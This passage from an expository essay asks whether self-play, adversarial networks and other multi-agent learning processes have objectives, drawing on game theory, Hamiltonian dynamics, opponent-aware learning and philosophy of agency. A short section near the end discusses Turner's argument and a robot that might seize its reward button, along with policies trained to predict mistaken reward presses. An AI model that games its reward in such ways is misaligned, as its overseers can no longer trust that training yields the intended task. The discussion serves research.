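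Large games have too many strategies to compute exact best responses. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues therefore introduced policy-space response oracles in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). This method trains each new response by reinforcement learning and estimates the payoffs between policies by playing them against each other. It covers several training schemes, which differ in the mixture of opponents that the new policy faces. Putting all the weight on the policies now in training gives ordinary independent learning, equal weights on past policies give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. While the mixture stays fixed, the learner has a fixed expected return to maximize, as in the last section. On the equilibrium view, the purpose of solving a sequence of these problems is to reach an equilibrium.

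### Self-play can raise exploitability

Plain self-play has no such mixture, and its updates need not lower exploitability. For example, when the policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) from the table plays a copy of itself, rock earns 0, paper 1/4 and scissors −1/4. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the move probabilities changes the policy to (0.5, 0.275, 0.225). The new policy beats the old one by 0.0125 per game, but its exploitability is higher, at 0.275 instead of 0.25. Rudolph and colleagues point out that naive self-play can end with a maximally exploitable policy, and that policy gradient learners in such games generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

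Defenders of the view can reply that this is a fault of the algorithm. In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) changed only the opponent, so that each player takes its gradient step against a best response to its own policy. In the example the best response is paper, against which rock earns −1, paper 0 and scissors 1. With the same step size, the policy now becomes (0.4, 0.25, 0.35), and its exploitability falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Lockhart and colleagues proved that such steps follow a generalized gradient of the policy's worst-case score. With a separate table entry for every decision, and under some further conditions, the policies approach equilibrium, so the method doesn't need to average them. With neural networks, the guarantee is only local.

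This reply shows that exploitability can be an objective in the full sense, a fixed function that updates are designed to improve, but not that plain self-play has that objective. A researcher can use exploitability to judge the policy that plain self-play produces, but the updates use no information about the worst-case opponent and may raise or lower exploitability. Training might still end up at the equilibrium, and Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned policy gradient methods were competitive with methods based on fictitious play and double oracle.

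### Many equilibria, and what they leave out

Having several equilibria is only a minor problem for treating the equilibrium as the objective in two-player zero-sum games. All equilibria give the same value, and a player can take its strategy from any of them without losing the guarantee. *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith* (Hofbauer, 2000) shows that in symmetric zero-sum games the equilibrium strategies form a single convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also an equilibrium strategy. Similarly, the loss on the cat and dog photographs is an objective even though it can have many minima.

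A harder problem is that equilibrium strategies can differ in how much they win from weak opponents, and exploitability does not measure this difference. In the disc game, the agent at the centre ties with everyone, so it has zero exploitability even though it never wins. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the rules of a game are changed so that players can always force a tie, finding an equilibrium becomes trivial, although the game may still have rich strategies worth discovering.

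They propose judging populations instead of single agents. Relative population performance is the value of a game in which one player picks agents from the first population and the other picks from the second. In transitive games, this compares the best agent in each. In all of these games, transitive or not, adding agents to a population can never lower its performance against any other, so performance on this measure can't cycle as the population grows.

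This measure also doesn't show how well a population can exploit a particular opponent. Take two populations of three evenly spaced agents in the disc game, one at distance 1 from the centre and one at distance 1/2. Each can mix its agents equally to get the same results as the centre, so their relative performance is zero. But against an opponent that always plays one agent from the outer population, the outer population can win 0.87 per game and the inner one only 0.43. For this reason, Balduzzi and colleagues also train agents to exploit the opponents they already beat, which widens the range of strategies in the population.

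The equilibrium gives the best guarantee available without knowledge of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, to come out ahead on average against someone who always plays rock, a player must play paper more often than scissors, and another opponent can exploit any policy that does this. The guarantee is a good reason to choose the equilibrium when opponents are unknown and possibly skilled, but a weaker one when the program will mostly face ordinary players.

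### More players, or no zero sum

With three players, the guarantee fails even if the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three choose at random, each earns 0 on average and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always choose heads while the third keeps playing its equilibrium strategy, the third loses 1 per round on average.

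In games that are not zero-sum, two players can each follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly together. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, double oracle responses overfit to one particular equilibrium. Computing an equilibrium also becomes hard in general, and in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three moves per player in which fictitious play never converges.

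Defenders can point out that exploitability, the total that players could gain by changing strategy one at a time, is still a fixed function that equals zero exactly at equilibrium. *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (2022) proves that an algorithm can reach a stationary point of exploitability in wider classes of games, though such a point may not be an equilibrium. Hofbauer shows that in some symmetric games that are not zero-sum, continuous best-response learning still reduces the possible gain to zero.

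The driving game lies outside that class. Suppose 60% of a large population drives on the left, a driver earns 1 on meeting someone on the same side and 0 otherwise, and drivers gradually switch to the better side. The average payoff rises steadily from 0.52 to 1, as Hofbauer's theorem for games with shared payoffs predicts. The average amount a driver could gain by choosing the better side starts at 0.08, rises to 0.125 when 75% drive on the left, and then falls to zero. The process ends at an equilibrium, but the fixed function it improves along the way is the average payoff.

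## The view that rotating dynamics have no objective

The third view holds that it is a mistake to look for an objective behind self-play or adversarial training, because the players' combined motion need not lower any function. Each player lowers its own loss, but the players' combined parameters may cycle, and a process that keeps returning to its starting point makes no lasting progress on any function of those parameters. In *Smooth markets*, Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) study games built from pairwise zero-sum interactions, a class that includes many generative adversarial networks and population self-play, and write that such a game "does not optimize any single function".

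*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives a test for whether several learners are jointly descending one function. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) covers the same mathematics at greater length.

### When several losses act as one

In a differentiable game, each player controls some of the parameters and has a loss that depends smoothly on all of them. The simultaneous gradient ξ collects the gradient of each player's loss with respect to that player's own parameters. If two players control one number each, x and y, then

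ξ = (∂ℓ₁/∂x, ∂ℓ₂/∂y)

When every player does gradient descent, the parameters move along −ξ, which is therefore the update field.

A potential function is a single function P whose gradient is ξ. If one exists, the players jointly do gradient descent on P, even if none of them has P as its loss. To find out whether one exists, we differentiate ξ again. This gives the Jacobian J (unrelated to the expected return J(θ)):

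| | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| **First entry of ξ** | ∂²ℓ₁/∂x² | ∂²ℓ₁/∂x∂y |
| **Second entry of ξ** | ∂²ℓ₂/∂y∂x | ∂²ℓ₂/∂y² |

If ξ is the gradient of P, both off-diagonal entries of J equal ∂²P/∂x∂y, so J is symmetric. Conversely, if the parameters can take any real values and J is symmetric everywhere, a potential exists. With a single parameter, J is one number and therefore symmetric, so the one-parameter retraining rule for the bank's model had to follow the gradient of some function.

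Every square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

J = S + A, where S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The game is a potential game if A is zero everywhere. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) introduced the name Hamiltonian game for the opposite case, in which S is zero everywhere.

A potential gives training an objective but doesn't guarantee that training converges. Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) give an example that amounts, with one choice of constant, to the losses 0.05x² − xy and 0.05y² − xy. The potential is 0.05(x² + y²) − xy, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). From (1, 1), both players increase their numbers forever, so they move away from the equilibrium as the potential falls from −0.9 without limit.

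The same paper proves that once games outside the pure cases are allowed, gradient learning can produce any continuous dynamical system, however chaotic. One can construct the game by giving each coordinate to a separate player and choosing that player's loss so that its slope in that coordinate matches the required speed. We therefore can't infer how the learners move together just from knowing that each one follows a gradient.

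### The conservation law

In a Hamiltonian game, the players conserve the quantity H = ½|ξ|², half the squared length of the simultaneous gradient. The proof takes three lines:

1. By the chain rule, ∇H = Jᵀξ.
2. The parameters move along −ξ, so H changes at the rate −ξᵀJᵀξ, which equals −ξᵀJξ because a number is its own transpose.
3. If J = A, then ξᵀAξ = ξᵀAᵀξ = −ξᵀAξ, so this number is zero and H stays constant.

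The name comes from classical mechanics, where the Hamiltonian is the total energy of a system. A frictionless pendulum speeds up as it falls and slows down as it rises, but its total energy stays the same.

The third line also applies to games with both parts. In every differentiable game, H changes at the rate −ξᵀSξ, so only the symmetric part can directly change the gradient's length. The antisymmetric part, which is the rotational component, only turns the gradient.

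### A game that goes in circles

The simplest Hamiltonian game has losses xy for player 1, who controls x, and −xy for player 2, who controls y. Player 1 wants x to have the opposite sign to y, and player 2 wants y to have the same sign as x. The simultaneous gradient is (y, −x), and its Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and 1 and −1 off the diagonal. The only equilibrium is (0, 0).

If both players adjust continuously, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. From (1, 0) the solution is

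x = cos t, y = sin t

so the players go round a circle of radius 1 forever, with H fixed at ½. Player 1's loss swings between −½ and ½, and player 2's loss does the reverse. No function of x and y can fall throughout this motion, because after each lap it would have to be lower than before at the same point. The disc game has the same structure: an agent that trains against its own copy follows this field in the opposite direction.

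Actual training takes separate steps. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the players move from (x, y) to (x − 0.1y, y + 0.1x). Squaring and adding the new coordinates gives 1.01(x² + y²), so every step increases the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1%:

| Steps | x | y | Squared distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.37 |
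| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.60 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.87 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 2.70 |

Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. Over the same stretch of time, 1,000 steps of 0.01 multiply the squared distance by about 1.1. If the players take turns instead, so that player 2 responds to player 1's new number, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays exactly constant, so the path remains on an ellipse.

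Most games combine rotation with some pull towards or away from a point. Letcher and colleagues tested the losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy, which combine a weak pull towards (0, 0) with a strong rotation. In continuous time, play spirals inwards. With a step size of η, each simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by (1 − η)² + 100η², which is below 1 only if η is less than 2/101, or about 0.02. Without the rotation, any step size below 2 would work. In their runs, gradient descent converged extremely slowly with a step size of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derived the general form of this step-size limit and identified strong rotation as one reason adversarial networks are hard to train.

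### Zero-sum games need not rotate

A zero-sum game can have a potential, so the conflict between the players does not by itself explain the circling in the xy game. Letcher and colleagues give an example with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²). The simultaneous gradient is (2x, −2y), which is the gradient of x² − y². Together the players do gradient descent on this function, with player 1 sending x to zero and player 2 sending y to infinity. Their interests are exactly opposed, but the dynamics don't rotate because neither player's number affects the other's gradient. *Smooth markets* covers a class of games that includes this one, so the claim that those games optimize no single function holds for the class in general but not for every game in it.

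Conversely, rotation doesn't require a zero-sum game. The losses x(y − 1) and −(x − 1)y add up to y − x, which is not constant, yet the players circle the point (1, 1). The two properties coincide when both losses are built only from products of one player's parameters with the other's, as in the xy game. With more than two players, requiring a game to be zero-sum hardly restricts it, because adding a player whose loss is minus the sum of the others' losses makes any game zero-sum.

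### Finding an objective or supplying one

Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) proposed symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), which adds a correction to counter the rotation. The players move along −(ξ + λAᵀξ) instead of −ξ, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The added term is always at right angles to ξ. In a potential game A is zero, so the method reduces to ordinary gradient descent. In a Hamiltonian game the added term is λ∇H, so the players also descend H.

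In the xy game, Aᵀξ is (x, y), which points directly away from the equilibrium, so moving in the opposite direction brings the players closer. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.82, compared with 1.01 with λ = 0.

The correction, SGA, also helped in small adversarial networks. Letcher and colleagues trained one on points from 16 clusters arranged in a grid. Under simultaneous gradient descent, the generator produced points from only some of the clusters and later switched between them, while with SGA it learned the whole grid. In a second test, the data varied equally in 75 directions. The network captured the variation in about one direction without SGA and approximately captured all 75 with it, with variances between 0.6 and 1.5 where the true value was 1.

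In a Hamiltonian game, the players' own updates leave H unchanged and only the correction lowers it, so the fall in H doesn't show that H was the game's objective. The correction can also make a player act against its own interest. At (1, −0.5) in the xy game, player 1 can lower its loss by increasing x, but SGA with λ = 1 decreases x. Letcher and colleagues accept this because they aim to reach a stable point and consider the players "but a means to an end".

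The equilibrium, however, belongs to the original game. If an objective is a condition on the end state, SGA helps training meet a condition that was already there, but if it is a function that the updates improve, the designer has supplied it. Even with that function, the adjusted updates are not the gradient of any potential. In the xy game with λ = 1, their Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal but still has 1 and −1 off it, so it isn't symmetric. H falls as the players spiral toward the equilibrium, but they don't follow its steepest descent.

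An earlier method, consensus optimization, supplies the function explicitly. Mescheder and colleagues add the same term, a multiple of H, to every player's loss. They first considered minimizing H alone, but found that this worked poorly in practice. H is also zero at every point where all the players' gradients vanish, including points that training should avoid. Keeping the original losses helps but does not remove this problem. Suppose both players have the loss −5(x² + y²), which is highest at (0, 0). Gradient descent moves away from that point, but consensus optimization with a weight of 1 on H moves towards it, because H pulls inward ten times as strongly as the losses push outward. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, also warn that the method can introduce spurious points of attraction into the training of adversarial networks.

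SGA handles this example correctly because A is zero, but it has a similar weakness when strong rotation surrounds a weakly repelling point. With the losses −0.05x² − xy and −0.05y² + xy, ordinary training spirals away from (0, 0), where each player's loss is at a maximum in its own parameter, but SGA with any λ above 0.1 spirals in towards it. Letcher and colleagues therefore add a test that chooses the sign of λ according to whether the nearby point appears to attract or repel.

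### A split of the Jacobian, not of the game

The split J = S + A holds separately at each setting of the parameters. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that it cannot, in general, divide the game itself into a potential game, which has an objective, and a Hamiltonian game, whose dynamics only circle.

One of their examples, with losses −xy for player 1 and xy + x³y for player 2, shows why. The off-diagonal entries of A have size 1 + 1.5x², so the rotation is 1 at x = 0 and 2.5 at x = 1. In a Hamiltonian game, the Jacobian must be the same everywhere, because second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation and a varying matrix could not stay antisymmetric. A potential game adds nothing to A, so the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game would have a constant A. This game is therefore not such a sum, yet its players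 move on closed loops, along which y²/2 + x²/2 + x⁴/4 is constant. Hamiltonian games are thus only a small part of the games whose players circle.

Zhou and colleagues offer two other decompositions, each into a potential part and a part that is exactly or nearly divergence-free. A field is divergence-free if the diagonal entries of its Jacobian sum to zero. Following such a field preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points can change shape but can't shrink onto a single point. If the paths also stay within a bounded region, almost every one returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often. If they don't, they may go to infinity.

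A divergence-free field can still have an objective. For example, the field (2x, −2y) is divergence-free and is the gradient of x² − y².

### Stable points and equilibria

Someone who gives up on a common function might still look for a common destination, but there is more than one candidate. At a local Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its loss by a small change of its own parameters. A stable fixed point, as Letcher and colleagues define it, is a point where ξ is zero, J is invertible and S is positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀSu is never negative for any direction u. Neither condition implies the other:

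- With losses x³ + xy and −xy, the point (0, 0) is stable but is not a local Nash equilibrium. If y stays at 0, player 1 can move to x = −0.1 and lower its loss to −0.001.
- If both players have the loss xy, the point (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium but is not stable. Neither player gains by moving alone, but a joint move to (0.1, −0.1) lowers both losses to −0.01.

In the second game, a method that always found equilibria would stop at a saddle point of a loss that both players share. Letcher and colleagues therefore aim for stable points, though they concede that neither stability nor equilibrium is an entirely satisfactory condition. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the 2018 paper defined a stable point as one where S is positive semidefinite throughout a neighbourhood, which makes every stable point a local Nash equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) prove that slightly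 stricter versions of the two conditions coincide in games built from pairwise zero-sum interactions.

For some systems, settling at a resting point would defeat the purpose. Letcher and colleagues mention curiosity modules, which set two objectives against each other to keep an agent searching for new experiences.

### Games with no measure of progress

The xy game is a delicate example, since adding a weak pull towards the centre turns the circle into an inward spiral. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructed games in which the failure is more robust. In the zero-sum one, player 1's loss is

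ℓ₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

and player 2's is −ℓ₁. The only point where both gradients vanish is (0, 0), which is a strict maximum for each player in its own parameter. Under continuous gradient descent, the squared distance from that point changes at the rate 2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴). This is positive at distances below 1 and negative beyond √2. From any other start the players end up in the ring between those distances, and since the ring contains no resting point, they go round it forever.

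Changing the algorithm doesn't help. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where every player's gradient is zero and almost never converges to a strict maximum. In a second game, both losses grow without limit as the parameters do, and the only point where every player's gradient is zero is again a strict maximum. A single loss that grew this way would have a minimum. In this game, every reasonable algorithm must either send both losses to infinity or keep moving forever without converging. Letcher ran a range of existing methods on it, including SGA and consensus optimization, and all 1,000 runs cycled. For the zero-sum game, he proved that these methods almost surely fail to converge if their step sizes are small enough.

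Adding a proper minimum does not guarantee that training converges, because the region from which training reaches that minimum can be so small that a randomly initialized run misses it with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

It follows that reasonable algorithms whose parameters stay bounded in these games have no measure of progress, which Letcher defines as a continuous function, bounded below, that falls at every step until the algorithm reaches a fixed point. This result is the best support for the third view because it rules out every such function, not just potentials. However, the games are two-parameter constructions, and Letcher leaves open whether the same thing happens in adversarial networks or multi-agent reinforcement learning, where minima with large regions of attraction might prevent it.

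### What the lack of a potential rules out

If the update field has no potential, the updates do not follow the steepest descent of any single function, but they may still lower one. With losses xy and 2xy, the simultaneous gradient is (y, 2x), whose Jacobian is not symmetric only because player 2 learns twice as fast. The function xy still falls throughout training, at the rate 2x² + y². The game with the weak pull and the strong rotation also has no potential, yet the squared distance from the equilibrium falls steadily under continuous play.

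Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) therefore go too far when they write that since "there is no single objective, there is no way to measure progress". They are right that an adversarial network's losses are a poor guide to the quality of its images. But to prove that progress can't be measured, they would need evidence about whole paths, not just an antisymmetric part in the Jacobian. A closed loop would be such evidence, because no function can keep falling all the way around it.

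A loop doesn't rule out every kind of objective. In Letcher's zero-sum game, a function could fall until the players reach their final loop and then stay constant, and he suggests that we may have to accept cycles as solutions. In the xy game, the equilibrium remains a fixed condition, and the players' average position over a full lap is exactly that equilibrium, much as the averages in fictitious play approach equilibrium while the moves keep cycling. The circling also doesn't show that the individual players lack goals, because at every moment each player is changing its own number in the direction that lowers its own loss.

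## The view that the players have goals and the joint process has none

The fourth view holds that each player in a game has its own goal, but the joint process that updates all the players has none.

In a generative adversarial network, three things could have a goal. The first is the generator's role, which is its part in training together with the loss that designers gave it. The second is the finished policy, the trained network that remains once the updates stop. The third is the joint update, the rule that changes the parameters of both networks. On the fourth view, roles have goals and the joint update doesn't, but this leaves open whether a finished policy has the goal of its role.

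### Freezing the opponents

The best argument for separating the players' roles from the joint update comes from testing what one player optimizes when the others stop learning. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe an ordinary "naive" learner that tries, at each update, to increase its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂). This return depends on both players' parameters, but the learner treats θ₂ as fixed at its current value.

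Take matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the players choose heads with probabilities p and q, player 1's expected payoff is

V₁ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If q is frozen at 0.6, this becomes 0.2(2p − 1), a fixed function that gradient ascent improves steadily until p = 1. Player 2 also has a fixed function when p is frozen. When both players learn, they circle the point p = q = 1/2, so, as in the xy game, there is no fixed function that their joint updates steadily improve.

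Each player's payoff also helps predict its next move, and the two payoffs, together with the learning rule, account for the whole cycle. Adding a third goal for the pair would not improve the prediction.

However, the test supports calling V₁ an objective of player 1's training only while player 2 stays fixed, because player 2's updates also change the value of V₁.

### Organisms and committees

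Biologists draw a similar distinction between evolved organisms and natural selection. According to Wilson's review of the philosopher Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha considers it well grounded to treat the products of selection as agents with goals, but thinks that treating selection itself as an agent often overreaches. An organism qualifies as an agent if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness. Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness.

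The difficulty is plainest under frequency-dependent selection, where a trait's fitness depends on how common it is. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, notes that there is then no fixed function from traits to fitness. His main example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which animals contest a resource worth V. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, two Doves share, and two Hawks fight at a cost of C to the loser. With V = 1 and C = 4, the payoffs are:

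| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1.5 | 1 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 0.5 |

Selection leads to a population of one quarter Hawks and three quarters Doves, close to the ratio of aggressive red-headed to milder black-headed birds among the Australian finches that Okasha discusses. Each animal then averages 0.375, compared with 0.5 in a population of only Doves. Selection has lowered average fitness, but no animal could do better as the other type. Okasha therefore counts the animals as adapted, in the sense that each plays a best response to the rest of the population.

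His treatment of rock-paper-scissors is less helpful to the fourth view. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Aggressive orange-throated males beat blue-throated ones, blue beats yellow, and yellow "sneakers" beat orange, so the share of each type rises and falls in a cycle. At any time most males are not playing a best response, and Okasha concludes that their strategies have no function, even though selection favoured each one at some point. If the same holds for training, a policy taken from a cycling process is not adapted to anything in particular, and distinguishing the policy from the process does not give the policy a goal.

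Groups of people provide another parallel. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss groups whose members are each consistent while their majority votes are not. Suppose a committee will buy a machine exactly if it is both safe and affordable:

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Member B** | Yes | No | No |
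| **Member C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the committee's own rule. List and Pettit don't take this to rule out group agents. The committee could vote only on safety and affordability, then apply the rule to decide whether to buy the machine. Its answers would then be consistent, but it would buy a machine that most members voted against. A group's coherence depends on how it combines its members' views, much as the correction in the last section changed where two players ended up without changing their losses.

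### What makes a player an agent

Player 1 in matching pennies is just one number and a rule for changing it, so it may seem too generous to say that it has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance sets a low standard, under which a system is an agent if treating it as pursuing an objective is a useful way to understand its behaviour. A frozen chess program easily meets this standard, since its opponent does well to assume that it is trying to win.

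*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter, causal test, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on slippery ice chooses to go left or right and moves the way it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse learned about the change, it would start choosing left. A rock blocking a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe got wider, so the rock is not an agent, however well it stops the water.

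By this test, the reinforcement learning process that trains a policy is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a changed environment. The finished policy generally is not an agent, because it no longer adapts. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program trained only against scissors will keep playing rock against an opponent who plays paper. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say a thermostat counts as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater.

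Their procedure varies one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, including the decision rules of other agents. Matching pennies shows why the test has to freeze the opponents. Suppose player 1 now wins 2 instead of 1 when both choose heads, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. With player 2 frozen at 45% heads, this change switches player 1's best choice from tails to heads. At the new equilibrium, however, player 1 still plays heads half the time, while player 2 plays heads only 40% of the time. Someone who compared only the two equilibria might therefore wrongly conclude that the change had mattered to player 2 and not to player 1.

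### Players that ignore each other's reactions

A critic of the view can object that a naive learner doesn't really pursue its payoff, because it ignores how its own changes will affect the other player's learning. Foerster and colleagues built a learner that takes one such reaction into account. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive opponent would take next. With step sizes δ and η for the two players, the update is approximately

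Δθ₁ = δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂]

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each player's parameters. The first term is the naive update. The second combines how much the opponent's parameters matter to player 1 with how player 1's parameters alter the opponent's next step.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Each player's policy could depend on both players' previous moves. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners mostly ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and 81% of them learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In repeated matching pennies, 98.8% of LOLA learners reached the equilibrium and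 no naive learners did.

The games and payoffs were the same for both kinds of learner, so a payoff alone does not determine what a player pursues. That also depends on which reactions its updates leave out. The bank in the section on on-policy learning likewise retrained its model as if its customers would not react.

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), which he describes as very rough intuitions, treats such omissions as a general phenomenon. A strategy can affect an agent's payoff directly, through its actions, and indirectly, because others know the strategy and respond to it. At a Nash equilibrium, each agent maximizes over the direct effect and ignores the indirect one. In the Hawk-Dove game above, a player at the equilibrium gets 0.375 whichever move it makes, so it gains nothing by switching. But if it always played Hawk and its opponent learned this, the opponent's best response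 would be Dove, and the player would get 1.

Demski suggests that learning produces partial agents by default, because it proceeds in episodes and gives credit within each one. Suppose a predictor could give a slightly worse answer to one question to make the next question easier. Training would penalize whatever part of the network produced the worse answer and reward whatever part answered the easier question well, and these need not be the same part. He thinks partial agency is often desirable, since we want predictions to fit the world rather than the reverse. If he is right, ignoring a channel of influence is a normal feature of learned goals and no reason to deny that a player has a goal.

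It is also not obvious what a complete version of the naive learner's goal would be. LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when both players use it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) illustrates the consequence with two riders on a tandem, whose losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners that start with x = y finish with a loss of 0 each. LOLA learners with the same start and a look-ahead step of 0.1 finish with about 0.44 each, because each rider pushes forward on the assumption that the other will give way. *COLA* (2022) attributes this "arrogant" behaviour to the mistaken assumption about the opponent and looks for updates that remain correct when both players look ahead.

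LOLA also needs access to its opponent's parameters. In a game where two players collect coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour, LOLA learners with this access picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from the opponent's behaviour.

So the objection refines the view but doesn't refute it. A role's goal is its payoff together with a list of what the learner treats as fixed.

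### One network in two roles

In self-play, both players are often the same network. Self-RedTeam, for instance, trains one language model as both attacker and defender. If a player is a network, there is only one player for the fourth view to assign goals to.

Self-play algorithms do freeze the opponent. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy averages zero against its own copy, so the gradient is nonzero only because the algorithm treats one copy as fixed while it differentiates with respect to the other. Both sides of the game then produce the same gradient, because each is optimized against the same policy.

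When the roles differ, their gradients can conflict. If a single number z serves as both x and y in the xy game, the two roles push it equally hard in opposite directions, so it never moves. The roles still have opposite losses, but the updates to the network's parameters follow the gradient of neither loss.

The causal test handles this case by assigning decisions that serve different utilities to different agents, even when those agents share hardware. But when Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a human and a robot that share a utility, it classes the two as one agent. The researchers attribute this error to the example violating an assumption of their method.

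When the players share one network, the view fails if it identifies players with networks. It can still hold if players are roles, but a network that serves two opposed roles may lack the unity of purpose that Okasha requires of an agent. Wilson argues that unity of purpose is a matter of degree in humans and other organisms, so the network might still count as an agent to some extent.

### What the finished policy pursues

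Even when a role has a clear loss and its own network, the trained policy may pursue something other than minimizing that loss. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues this for the policy gradient methods described earlier. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if rubbish is in view, grab it". If the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has not reinforced any thoughts about reward.

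One reply is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red objects. In self-play, what accompanies winning depends on the opponents, so training in the same role against different opponents could produce policies with different aims.

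The answer is weaker when the reward and the intended task differ during training. If the button is sometimes pressed by mistake, a policy that predicts the presses can earn more reward than one that only collects rubbish, so training may favour the policy that predicts presses.

A contributor to the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that even the methods Turner has in mind can produce policies that pursue reward. In the contributor's example, pulling the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and pulling the right gives 0. A simple network without inputs learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the rewards are swapped after training. A recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, can learn to adapt to such swaps. After perhaps five unrewarded pulls, it switches to the right lever, even though its parameters are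 frozen.

This also qualifies what Kenton and colleagues say about finished policies. The simple network fails their test and the recurrent one passes it, at least for the kind of change that occurred in training. Whether a finished policy has a goal therefore depends on what it learned, and can't be determined from its role's loss. A role can have a goal that the trained program lacks, but the claim about roles is unaffected because it concerns the direction of the updates.

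### Goals that belong to the pair

The view's other claim, that the joint process has no goal, is not always true. Actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning, pairs an actor that chooses actions with a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model these as two agents with different utilities. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that estimate. Neither agent's utility is the reward itself.

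Together, the actor and critic still pursue reward. Suppose the left button pays 1 and the right one 0, and the critic's estimates start at 0.2 for left and 0.6 for right. The actor presses right, and the critic lowers its estimate for right each time no reward arrives. Once that estimate drops below 0.2, the actor presses left, and the critic's estimate for left rises towards 1. If the rewards are then swapped, the pair switches to the right button in the same way. Kenton and colleagues show that when the model leaves out the details of how the actor and critic interact, the pair is correctly described as a single agent that tries to influence the reward.

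A joint process can also improve a fixed function without having it as a goal. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, if the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs are −2 − p + 2q and −2 − q + 2p. Two naive learners lower their probabilities of cooperating at the same rate, so together they do gradient descent on the total payoff, p + q − 4, although neither has the goal of lowering it. If each player gets a bonus of 2 for cooperating, both learners raise their probabilities and the total goes up. The actor and critic changed their behaviour to keep the reward high when the buttons were swapped, but these learners do nothing to keep the total low when the payoffs change, so by the causal test lowering it was never their joint goal.

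## The view that the goal is where the process settles

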